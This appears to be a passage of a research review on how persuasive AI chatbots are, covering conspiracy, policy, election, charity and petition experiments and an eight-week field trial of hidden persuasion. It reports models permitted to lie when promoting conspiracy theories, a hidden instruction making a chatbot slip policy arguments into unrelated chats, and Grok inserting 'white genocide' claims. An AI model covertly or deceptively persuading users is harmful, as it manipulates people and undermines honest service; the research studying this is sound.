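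Language models can also persuade people when the truth is not on their side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They told the models to argue either for the theory or against it, and allowed them to lie. On average, belief rose substantially when the models argued for the theory and fell substantially when they argued against it. Arguments against the theory produced more of the very large changes, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy theory.

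### Policy questions

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, because there is often a lot of evidence against them that believers have never seen. People disagree about taxes or immigration for other reasons too, including their values. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion on such questions. Many of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The issues were politically balanced, and the model argued for a position the researchers had chosen in advance. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

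The average effect across the conditions was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the model's position at the start. The overall figure is lower because it includes people who already agreed, and someone who starts at 90 can't move up by 15. The conspiracy trials recruited only people who disagreed with the model, so the 15.2-point figure is the closer comparison. It makes the effects on policy views and conspiracy beliefs look more alike than the averages suggest.

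Among the strongest models then available, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 had 10.5, and xAI's Grok-3 had 9.1. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had 8.6. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the gap of roughly three points seems to come from the later stages of training, in which developers shape how a model responds. By comparison, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points.

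The researchers also tried to make the models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would change the user's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models, which had started at 7.3 points, but only about 0.6 to that of commercial ones. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point.

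The researchers also estimated what someone could achieve by using all the best methods together. They used one part of the data to pick the most persuasive combinations and another part to measure them. Using the same data for both would have exaggerated the effect, because the winners would have been picked partly for good luck. Small, noisy nudge trials exaggerate for the same reason. Measured on fresh data, the best combinations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had started out opposed.

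Correcting for publication bias shrank the estimated average effect of nudges, but it would probably change these figures little. An average over tens of thousands of people has a random error of well under a point, and a researcher would have to hide a great deal of contrary data to make an effect of zero look like nine points. A more serious concern is that paid volunteers who have agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot may not be like everyone else.

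### Does the conversation matter?

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared a generic message written by a language model with messages tailored to the reader and with interactive exchanges. All of them moved attitudes relative to a control group, but the tailored messages and the exchanges had little more effect than the generic message. This seems to conflict with the idea that conversation makes these models so persuasive.

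Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made a similar comparison with a 200-word message. GPT-4o's message moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation added 2.9. GPT-4.5's message moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6. For both models, the message alone produced about two thirds of the total effect.

This partly explains the disagreement, because an extra three points is hard to detect in a smaller experiment. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25, a trial that compares only final ratings needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point difference. Adjusting for initial ratings reduces this number considerably. The two studies largely agree on tailoring, since Argyle and colleagues could not have detected an effect of less than half a point.

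Even the larger study doesn't show that the back-and-forth itself makes the conversation more persuasive. A nine-minute conversation usually contains much more text than a 200-word message, and therefore more arguments. To isolate the effect of the back-and-forth, an experiment would have to compare the conversation with a static text of the same length and content.

A different team also found a large effect in a trial with 3,160 participants. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla and colleagues (2026) report that one openly persuasive conversation about an economic policy moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, whereas eight weeks of arguments slipped into ordinary chats barely moved them. The single conversation changed the result of a yes-or-no question about the policy by 21 percentage points. Someone who is close to undecided needs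 only a small change of attitude to switch from no to yes, so this is not equivalent to a 21-point change on an attitude scale.

### Candidates

Voters already know a lot about the main candidates in a national election, and many feel strongly about them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether a language model could still change their support for a candidate. Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned thousands of voters to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates (Trump or Harris in the 2024 US election). The conversations lasted about six minutes, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, and moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

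Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved nearly four points toward Harris. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump model moved less. In Canada and Poland, voters who had opposed the model's candidate moved by about ten points.

It isn't clear why the American effect was so much smaller. American voters may have already heard most of the arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite earlier experiments, with human persuaders, in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. If so, a chatbot should have more influence in a local council race than in a presidential race, and more still on an obscure ballot measure. Even four points is more than campaigns usually get from an advertisement, and a small shift can matter in a close election, but these are points on a rating scale, not a share of votes.

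### Models against ordinary people

The comparisons so far have been with people who heard no argument. To learn whether a model is *unusually* persuasive, an experimenter has to compare it with a person making the same case.

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues paired 900 Americans with either another participant or GPT-4 for a short online debate and assigned each side a position to defend. The debates followed a fixed sequence of opening, rebuttal and conclusion. In half of them, the opponent received personal information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

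When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people who had no such information. With that increase, if 30 in 100 people would have moved towards a human opponent, about 44 would move towards GPT-4. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 26 to 161 percent. Without the personal information, GPT-4's odds were about 21 percent higher than a human's, a difference too small to rule out chance in an experiment of this size.

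This suggests that personal information is very useful to a persuader, but it added less than half a point in the much larger British study. That study deserves more weight because of its size and because it tested several ways of using such information, all of which had small effects. The settings also differ. GPT-4 had only a few turns in a debate with fixed stages, so its choice of arguments may have mattered more than in a free conversation, where people tell the model what they care about as they go.

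*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined seven studies that had compared models with human persuaders. The average difference was practically zero (*g* = 0.02, where *g* is a version of *d* with a small correction for sample size). This doesn't show that language models are no more powerful than reminders, even though the corrected average for nudges is a similar 0.04. The nudge figure is the difference between people who got a nudge and people who didn't, while the figure for models is the difference between people who heard a model's arguments and people who heard a human's. That difference would be the same if both persuaders moved people by ten points or if neither moved them at all.

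Results also varied considerably between studies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that most of this variation was associated with the choice of model, the topic, and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message. He thinks this explains why newer studies of live conversation favour the models. That is plausible, but seven studies are very few for separating three influences, and Hölbling and colleagues found none of the three statistically significant when they examined each alone. The newest model in their data was Claude 3.7, released in February 2025. Their meta-analysis is good evidence that the models of 2023 and 2024 were about as persuasive as the people they were compared with, who were mostly not experts, but it provides little evidence about later models.

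### Models against experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, revised November) tested newer models against much stronger human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three experiments on attitudes, the researchers instructed all the models to persuade by providing information.

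The human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online, ordinary people selected through a four-round persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had competed at world championship level, and each held about five practice conversations with real participants before the experiment. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers. The experts knew the issues in advance and had time to research them. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and the best persuaders could win £1,000 bonuses.

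A website randomly assigned each listener to a persuasive conversation with a model or a human, or to a control conversation in which a model discussed something non-political. Listeners weren't told whether the other party was human. In the persuasive conversations, the two sides took turns writing about one of ten British policy questions, typically for six exchanges over 14 minutes. Before and after the conversation, listeners answered three questions about the policy on scales from 0 to 100, and the average measured their attitude.

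Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimated the effects with the model

$$\text{after} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{before} + \gamma_{\text{group}} + \delta_{\text{issue}} + \lambda\,\text{attempt} + u_{\text{persuader}} + v_{\text{listener}} + \varepsilon$$

The quantity of interest is γ, which measures how much higher attitudes ended up with each kind of persuader than in the control group, among people who started with the same attitude. The next two terms allow for differences between issues and for how many of these conversations the listener had already had. The terms *u* and *v* allow for some persuaders being better than others and some listeners being easier to persuade. Without *u*, the analysis would treat 1,030 conversations with 56 debaters as if each had involved a different debater.

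In the first two experiments, the models moved people by 13.9 points on average. In the first, the elite debaters moved people 6.0 points less than the models did, or roughly eight points. The models were also more persuasive than both groups of ordinary people. In a third experiment, the canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, and the models moved them 5.9 points more than that (interval 4.3 to 7.5).

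The researchers found no individual human persuader who exceeded the models. Each debater had only about 18 conversations, so individual scores are noisy, but the researchers could estimate how much persuaders in the same group really differed, and the standard deviation was only about 0.7 points. If debaters average eight points with that spread, one who matched the models at nearly 14 would be about eight standard deviations above the average.

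The researchers also checked whether dropout could explain the models' advantage. About 5 percent of listeners left before giving a final rating in the first experiment and about 4 percent in the second, with slightly more leaving the human persuaders than the models. The models still outperformed the human persuaders when the researchers recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about the missing people. Their analysis leaves out people who never reached a conversation or who failed an attention check, so the figures are closer to the effect of having a conversation than to the effect of being offered one.

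### Coaching the debaters and slowing the model

After the first experiment, the debaters got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own past results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments in their conversations. Forty-three debaters then competed with this help.

The same experiment included a model that had to write at human speed. The researchers delayed its replies by about a minute and a half and limited their length. Models don't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers reset the target every day. If the debaters' average message had *E* words, and the model had averaged *M* words over a share *p* of the planned conversations, the target for the next day was

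$$\ell = \frac{E - pM}{1-p}$$

For example, if the debaters averaged 51 words and the model had averaged 60 by the halfway point, the next target would be 42 words, to bring its final average down to 51.

| | Words per message | Delay before reply | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
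| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |

The coached debaters were still about four points behind the unrestricted models, but they tied with the slowed one. The 1.9-point difference between the first two rows isn't a reliable measure of the effect of coaching, because the figures come from separate experiments and the researchers didn't randomly decide which debaters got coaching. The debaters had also gained experience in the meantime, and those who came back may have been the keener ones. The tie with the slowed model is more reliable, because both were tested in the same experiment with randomly assigned listeners.

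The tie suggests that the models' advantage over a well-prepared human comes mostly from writing more in the same time, rather than from special insight into the listener.

The result may not extend far beyond this kind of chat. An unrestricted model sent almost 300 words at once, while a debater had to type about 54 by hand. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for an answer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues imposed these rules so that nobody could secretly use a chatbot, and they acknowledge that the rules may have slowed people down. A campaign worker who answers text messages can often paste in a prepared paragraph. A canvasser on a doorstep can say 300 words in about two minutes and see the listener's face. The researchers mention recent experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, but those experiments don't show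 that a model would beat a canvasser in person.

The human persuaders were also strangers to the listeners, so they lacked the advantage that a friend or family doctor has. The listeners had all chosen to take part in paid surveys. The models' advantage appeared in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined, but none of those subgroups included people who would never agree to such a conversation.

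The canvassers moved strangers by almost seven points in a quarter of an hour, more than half the models' effect in the same experiment. A good argument from an attentive person is already a strong influence compared with most nudges. But a canvasser can talk to only one household at a time, and in this experiment cost £140 an hour, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

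### Raising money for charity

People who have just listened to an argument for ten minutes may report a change of mind out of politeness, or because they guessed what the experimenter hopes to find. The fourth experiment therefore measured what participants did with money.

The charity was Save the Children, and the human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Conversations typically took ten minutes. Afterwards, each of the 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity and keep the rest.

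People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The difference was 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). With the AI, the share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher, and donors gave an average of 12.9 pence more.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is much less certain than the AI's lead of 14.7 pence. The control group had only 341 people, so the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be as low as 1.5 pence or as high as 11.6. If the AI's lead stayed the same, the AI would be about eleven times as effective as the canvassers at the low figure and a little over twice as effective at the high one.

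Participants also rated their conversation partner on seven ways of encouraging people to give, such as stirring emotions, helping them plan a donation, and explaining what the money would do. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, even though its instructions covered only explaining what the money would do. It might have used every technique better, or it might equally be that people who had been convinced gave high marks to everything, which the researchers suggest as a partial explanation.

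The donation result makes it less likely that politeness explains the whole effect, since donating cost people money. But the most they could give was £1, which they had just received for taking part, while AppcoUK's real donors had given an average of about £36.50 each. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say the effect may be different when more is at stake, as with a large or regular donation or a vote.

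## Do the effects last, and do they appear in ordinary use?

The effects in the last section come from ratings that people gave within minutes of a conversation researchers had paid them to have. When researchers asked the same people again about a month later, between a third and a little over half of the effect on political attitudes usually remained. After five to ten months, about a seventh remained. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes may also rarely get political arguments from it. In an eight-week field experiment, arguments that a chatbot slipped into everyday conversations had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

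### How much is left after weeks and months

The most durable result comes from the conspiracy experiments of Costello, Pennycook and Rand. According to The Decoder's *Tailored AI counter evidence can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, study finds*, the drop in belief was unchanged after two months, even for theories such as fraud in the 2020 US election. There is reason for some caution about the early figures, because the researchers added a file of correction data to the study's public dataset (2024) in September 2026. The dataset's description now lists 2,044 believers in the main analyses.

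Effects on political attitudes have faded more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained a month after people talked with GPT-4o. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained after a month in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues.

How long a persuasive effect appears to last can depend on how it is measured. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Its effect on a five-point scale fell from 0.36 points right after the conversation to 0.21 five weeks later, leaving 57 percent of the original effect. Over the same period, the increase in the share of people who supported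 the policy fell from about 13 percentage points to about five, leaving 38 percent.

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited everyone from their experiments to answer the same questions again. Of the 4,055 people in the attitude experiments, 2,782 did so, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation and again chose how much to give away. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation.

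| Study | Subject | Time since conversation | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | About all |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | British policy | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Election candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration policy | 5 weeks | 57% (38% on the yes-or-no measure) |
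| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI | British policy | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, humans | British policy | 5–10 months | 5%, not detectable |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, donations | Charity | 4.5 months | Not detectable |

These figures suggest that political effects fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect shrank by 60 percent every month, about 0.01 percent would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 14 percent remained. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

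An experiment that surveyed its participants repeatedly supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either argued that social media benefits mental health or gave a balanced account. The difference between the two groups was 0.17 standard deviations that week and 0.10 three weeks later. It then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several weeks and was 0.03 after about nine weeks, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

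It isn't clear why the effect on conspiracy beliefs faded so much less. People may have little reason to return to a supposed piece of evidence once they learn it is false, but those who have softened a little on immigration will soon hear the other side again. The studies also differed in their models, participants and follow-up dates, so the topic may not be the reason.

A few other experiments have found effects that last for weeks or months. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 made people less confident in their political views but not more confident, and the loss of confidence lasted up to 21 days. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in moral judgement had not faded after two weeks. This evidence is weak because it comes from about 45 people and is only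 just statistically significant after two outliers are removed.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment in which patients had access to a chatbot until the end of a doctor's visit. The chatbot's effect on the diagnostic tests they received was still visible three to six months later. The original advice may have had a lasting influence, or the patients may have kept consulting other AI tools on their own.

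### Were people just being polite?

Like the charity experiment, the follow-up survey helps check whether people change their answers only to please the researchers, which psychologists call a demand effect. To do this ten months later, a participant would have to remember which side the chatbot took and still want to please them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore argue that politeness and careless answers are poor explanations for effects that last for months.

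This is a good argument, but only for the 1.9 points that lasted, which are probably real changes of opinion. The 11 points that disappeared could have been real changes that wore off, polite answers, or a mixture. A follow-up survey can't separate these because all of them would fade. Politeness is a less plausible explanation for the models' lead over the human persuaders, since listeners didn't know which they were talking to and had equal reason to please either.

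Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also use the follow-up to examine whether the models' long, fast messages left listeners little time to think of objections. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, so in that case the models' effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Instead, the models kept 14 percent of their effect and the humans kept 5 percent. But the interval for the human persuaders reaches 1.9 points, about a quarter of their original effect, so we can't tell whose influence faded faster.

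### Receiving a message and accepting it

A conversation can only persuade someone who has it. The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, in which a person must first *receive* a message and then *accept* it. Across a whole population,

$$\text{average effect} = P(\text{receive}) \times \text{average effect on those who receive}$$

If 2 percent of voters have a conversation that moves them by ten points, the average voter moves by 0.2 points. Survey experiments pay people to take part, so nearly all participants have the conversation. The experiments therefore measure how far a conversation moves people, but not how many voters would have one in ordinary use.

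Chen and colleagues used these two steps to compare chatbots with campaign advertising. In their survey experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher speaking about his students. They found no evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. They then estimated the cost of persuading one voter in the real world by dividing the cost of reaching a person by the chance that reaching them changes their mind.

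To find out what it costs to start a conversation, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. They assumed that each conversation had a 5 percent chance of winning a supporter, the rate their survey experiment found after a month, which gives about $74 per persuaded voter ($3.68/0.05). Paying people a dollar to take part reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, reduced it to $48.

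Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if people saw the video as a YouTube ad they couldn't skip. The median answer was 14 percent, but the team used the lowest, 1 percent, which reduces the five-point effect to 0.05 points. At five cents per view, the cost is $0.05/0.0005, or $100 per persuaded voter.

These assumptions strongly favour the chatbot. With the experts' median answer, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot's effect would be as large in the real world as in a survey. They acknowledge that this may overstate the effect, since the people they recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage with the chatbot than those recruited through Meta. But they tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and later models have been more persuasive than human experts. We therefore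 can't tell from these estimates which method is cheaper now.

Few people appear to accept such an invitation. The advertisement that offered a dollar reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and perhaps 57,000 persuaded voters. A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, because people already bring the chatbot their own questions.

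### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran a field experiment from August to early October 2026 to find out what a company could achieve with a subtler attempt.

They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up for a chatbot service that the researchers had built to resemble the commercial ones. It offered web search, voice conversations and a choice between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People could bring along a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they already used. After four weeks, in which participants got used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

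- 1,422 people had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment from the government to everyone.
- 1,106 people had the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also had the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is easy to bring up in conversations about jobs, money or automation. AI companies also have some interest in the policy as a response to job losses. The chatbot's hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences about basic income when they fit naturally, at most once per conversation. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations on subjects of their choice.

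At the end of the eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (interval −0.000 to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. This was barely statistically significant in the researchers' preregistered one-sided test. In weekly surveys during the experiment, the researchers detected no effect in any week and no clear sign that one was building up. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (interval 0.31 to 0.41), or 0.49 points on the same scale. In a ballot measure on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have changed the result by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

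The models were capable of persuading people about basic income. In a separate survey experiment, a single conversation on the subject shifted people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Forty percent of the people in the hidden-argument group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. The subject came up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, even though the researchers had chosen it partly because it could be raised in many contexts. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic questions on the home page, and the share rose to 60 percent. They estimate that it would have taken another 11 weeks to reach 60 percent without these additions.

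Some mentions also contained little persuasion. When the chatbot was supposed to argue against basic income, it often began by describing the benefits. By the time the final survey opened, the chatbot had argued its assigned side with only 44 percent of the group, according to a classifier.

We can work out roughly how much of the weak result comes from this lack of exposure. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment by this share gives the effect of hearing an argument:

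$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

So lack of exposure cut the effect roughly in half. If it were the whole explanation, people who heard an argument would have moved by about 0.36 standard deviations, as they did in the open conversation, but they moved by only about a fifth of that. Most of the difference between hidden and open persuasion therefore arose at the second step, when people who had heard an argument either accepted it or didn't.

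One likely reason is that an aside is a much weaker argument than a conversation on the subject. In a typical conversation where the hidden instruction took effect, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The social media experiment from July supports this explanation. The researchers also hid the chatbot's instructions but paid people to discuss the subject, and attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations.

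The delay between argument and survey may matter too. People rated basic income immediately after the open conversation, but they might have read a hidden argument weeks before the final survey. The effect of assignment was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of that survey, and 0.06 among those who had given it one in the previous week. This pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers defined the groups after the fact by what people had chosen to talk about, but it fits the rapid early fading in the follow-up studies.

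Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla also tested whether more exposure produced more persuasion. They replayed each person's earlier conversations with the hidden instruction switched on to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

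This result makes a large cumulative effect from a few more asides unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one. If every such conversation had the same small effect, the extra one would have added only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably.

### What the users noticed

Participants noticed the hidden arguments to some extent. Compared with the control group, they rated the chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 higher for bias. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, both by 0.11 standard deviations. These differences are small, but each is more than three times the effect on attitudes to basic income. Trust in the service didn't measurably change, and neither did the number of messages participants sent, though they were paid to keep using it.

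People rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than a control conversation about autumn on how much it tried to persuade them. It moved attitudes about ten times as far as the hidden arguments and was about twelve times as noticeable on this measure. A company that wanted a larger effect could raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would then be more likely to notice and leave. Outsiders could also detect a change by regularly sending the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

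Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Basic income is an obscure issue with supporters in both parties, and the researchers expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also paid people to chat and steered them towards economic subjects.

Other features of the study probably made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers didn't train the models to be more persuasive or give them biased sources. Participants had used the service for only a few weeks, and they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. A company that someone has trusted for years might be more persuasive.

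The experiment also can't show how long either effect lasts. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the effect of the hidden arguments was so small. As a result, they didn't measure whether the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted.

### How often people talk politics with chatbots

A chatbot has its best chance to persuade when the user brings up politics. On the researchers' service, 0.04 percent of conversations were about abortion, 0.3 percent about immigration and 0.7 percent about the war in Iran. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 percent. Only 1,501 of 202,521 conversations (0.74 percent) were about the 2026 midterm elections, even though the campaign was under way in all three states.

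Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla cite similar figures from Anthropic for American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. The broader category of politics, public policy and social issues accounted for 5.75 percent.

Regular users have political conversations more often than these percentages suggest. The 1,501 election conversations came from 3,160 people over eight weeks, or nearly one for every two participants. At Claude's rate of 5.75 percent, someone who has ten conversations a week would touch on politics or social issues about once every two weeks. These are averages, though, and people differ widely. Those who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and earlier research suggests that their opinions are the hardest to change.

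## Can nudges and AI conversations be compared on one scale?

Before correction for publication bias, the average published nudge looks slightly stronger than an *overt* AI conversation, in which the chatbot openly argues for a position. After correction, it looks about as weak as *stealth* persuasion, in which a chatbot slips arguments into conversations about other things. But these figures come from experiments with different outcomes, different people and different rules about which participants to count. A few studies have compared AI persuasion with a more ordinary influence on the same outcome. Chatbots did somewhat better than campaign advertisements and far better than placing a product near the top of a list.

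### Four effects in one unit

The two nudge averages in the table come from Maier and colleagues, and the two AI effects come from the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. The last column converts *d* into the chance that a randomly chosen treated person scores higher than a randomly chosen untreated one.

| Intervention | *d* | 95% interval | Chance that the treated person scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
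| Published nudges, uncorrected | 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.48 | 61.9% |
| Published nudges, corrected | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 | 51.1% |
| One overt AI conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 | 60.0% |
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 | 51.0% |

The translation assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred *d* apart. If we draw one person from each group, the difference between their scores averages *d* and has a standard deviation of √2, because both people's scores vary. The chance that this difference is positive is

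$$P(\text{treated} > \text{untreated}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. For the overt conversation, 0.36/1.414 is 0.255, and Φ(0.255) is 0.60. So if we paired 100 people who had the conversation with 100 who didn't, the person who had it would be closer to the chatbot's position in about 60 pairs. With no effect, the number would be 50. This doesn't mean that the conversation persuaded 60 percent of people.

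When the outcome is yes or no, most pairs tie. If we split the ties evenly, the chance is 50 percent plus half the difference in percentage points. The overt conversation changed the result of a hypothetical ballot on basic income by 21 points, which gives 60.5 percent. The 1.4-point effect from the two American nudge units gives 50.7 percent. Both are close to the figures in the table.

The uncorrected nudge average is at least as large as the AI effect, so nudges look weaker than chatbots only after correction. How much weaker depends on the correction used. The overt conversation is nine times as strong as a nudge if the corrected average is 0.04, but only about three times as strong if it is 0.11, the estimate that Maier and colleagues got from the most precise results. Other corrections by Szaszi and colleagues gave averages between −0.01 and 0.08, and a ratio is meaningless if the average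 nudge effect may be zero.

The comparison also depends on which nudges and which outcome are chosen. In the journal studies that DellaVigna and Linos collected, which left out defaults, nudges raised the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points from a baseline of about 26 percent. By the rough conversion for yes-or-no outcomes, that is a *d* of 0.20. The 21-point ballot effect is a *d* of at least 0.42, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.5. On this comparison, even the uncorrected nudge effect is less than half as large as the effect of the conversation.

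Simmons and colleagues give an example on Data Colada of how a shared number can mislead. Suppose one structure is two storeys high, another is two metres high, and a third is two Taylor Swifts high. The average height is 2, with no variation, but that average is meaningless. Standardising carries a similar risk. It expresses a change in salad purchases and a change in opinion about basic income in the same unit, but it doesn't show whether one standard deviation of the first matters as much as one standard deviation of the second.

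### Actions and opinions

Nudge trials usually record what people do, or at least what they choose in a hypothetical situation, while most AI trials ask what people think. Of the 12 comparisons between models and human persuaders in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, ten measured attitudes, one measured an intention and one measured behaviour. If opinions are easier to change than actions, a direct comparison overstates the effect of AI relative to nudges.

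The largest test of AI persuasion on political action had a different result. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models try to win their support for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

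The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second, support for the petition itself rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. A 19.7-point difference in a yes-or-no outcome is at least 0.39 standard deviations, so on the common scale, behaviour moved more than twice as far as attitudes. The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation about eight pence more from their bonus than the control group did. (In the later donation experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI also raised giving.)

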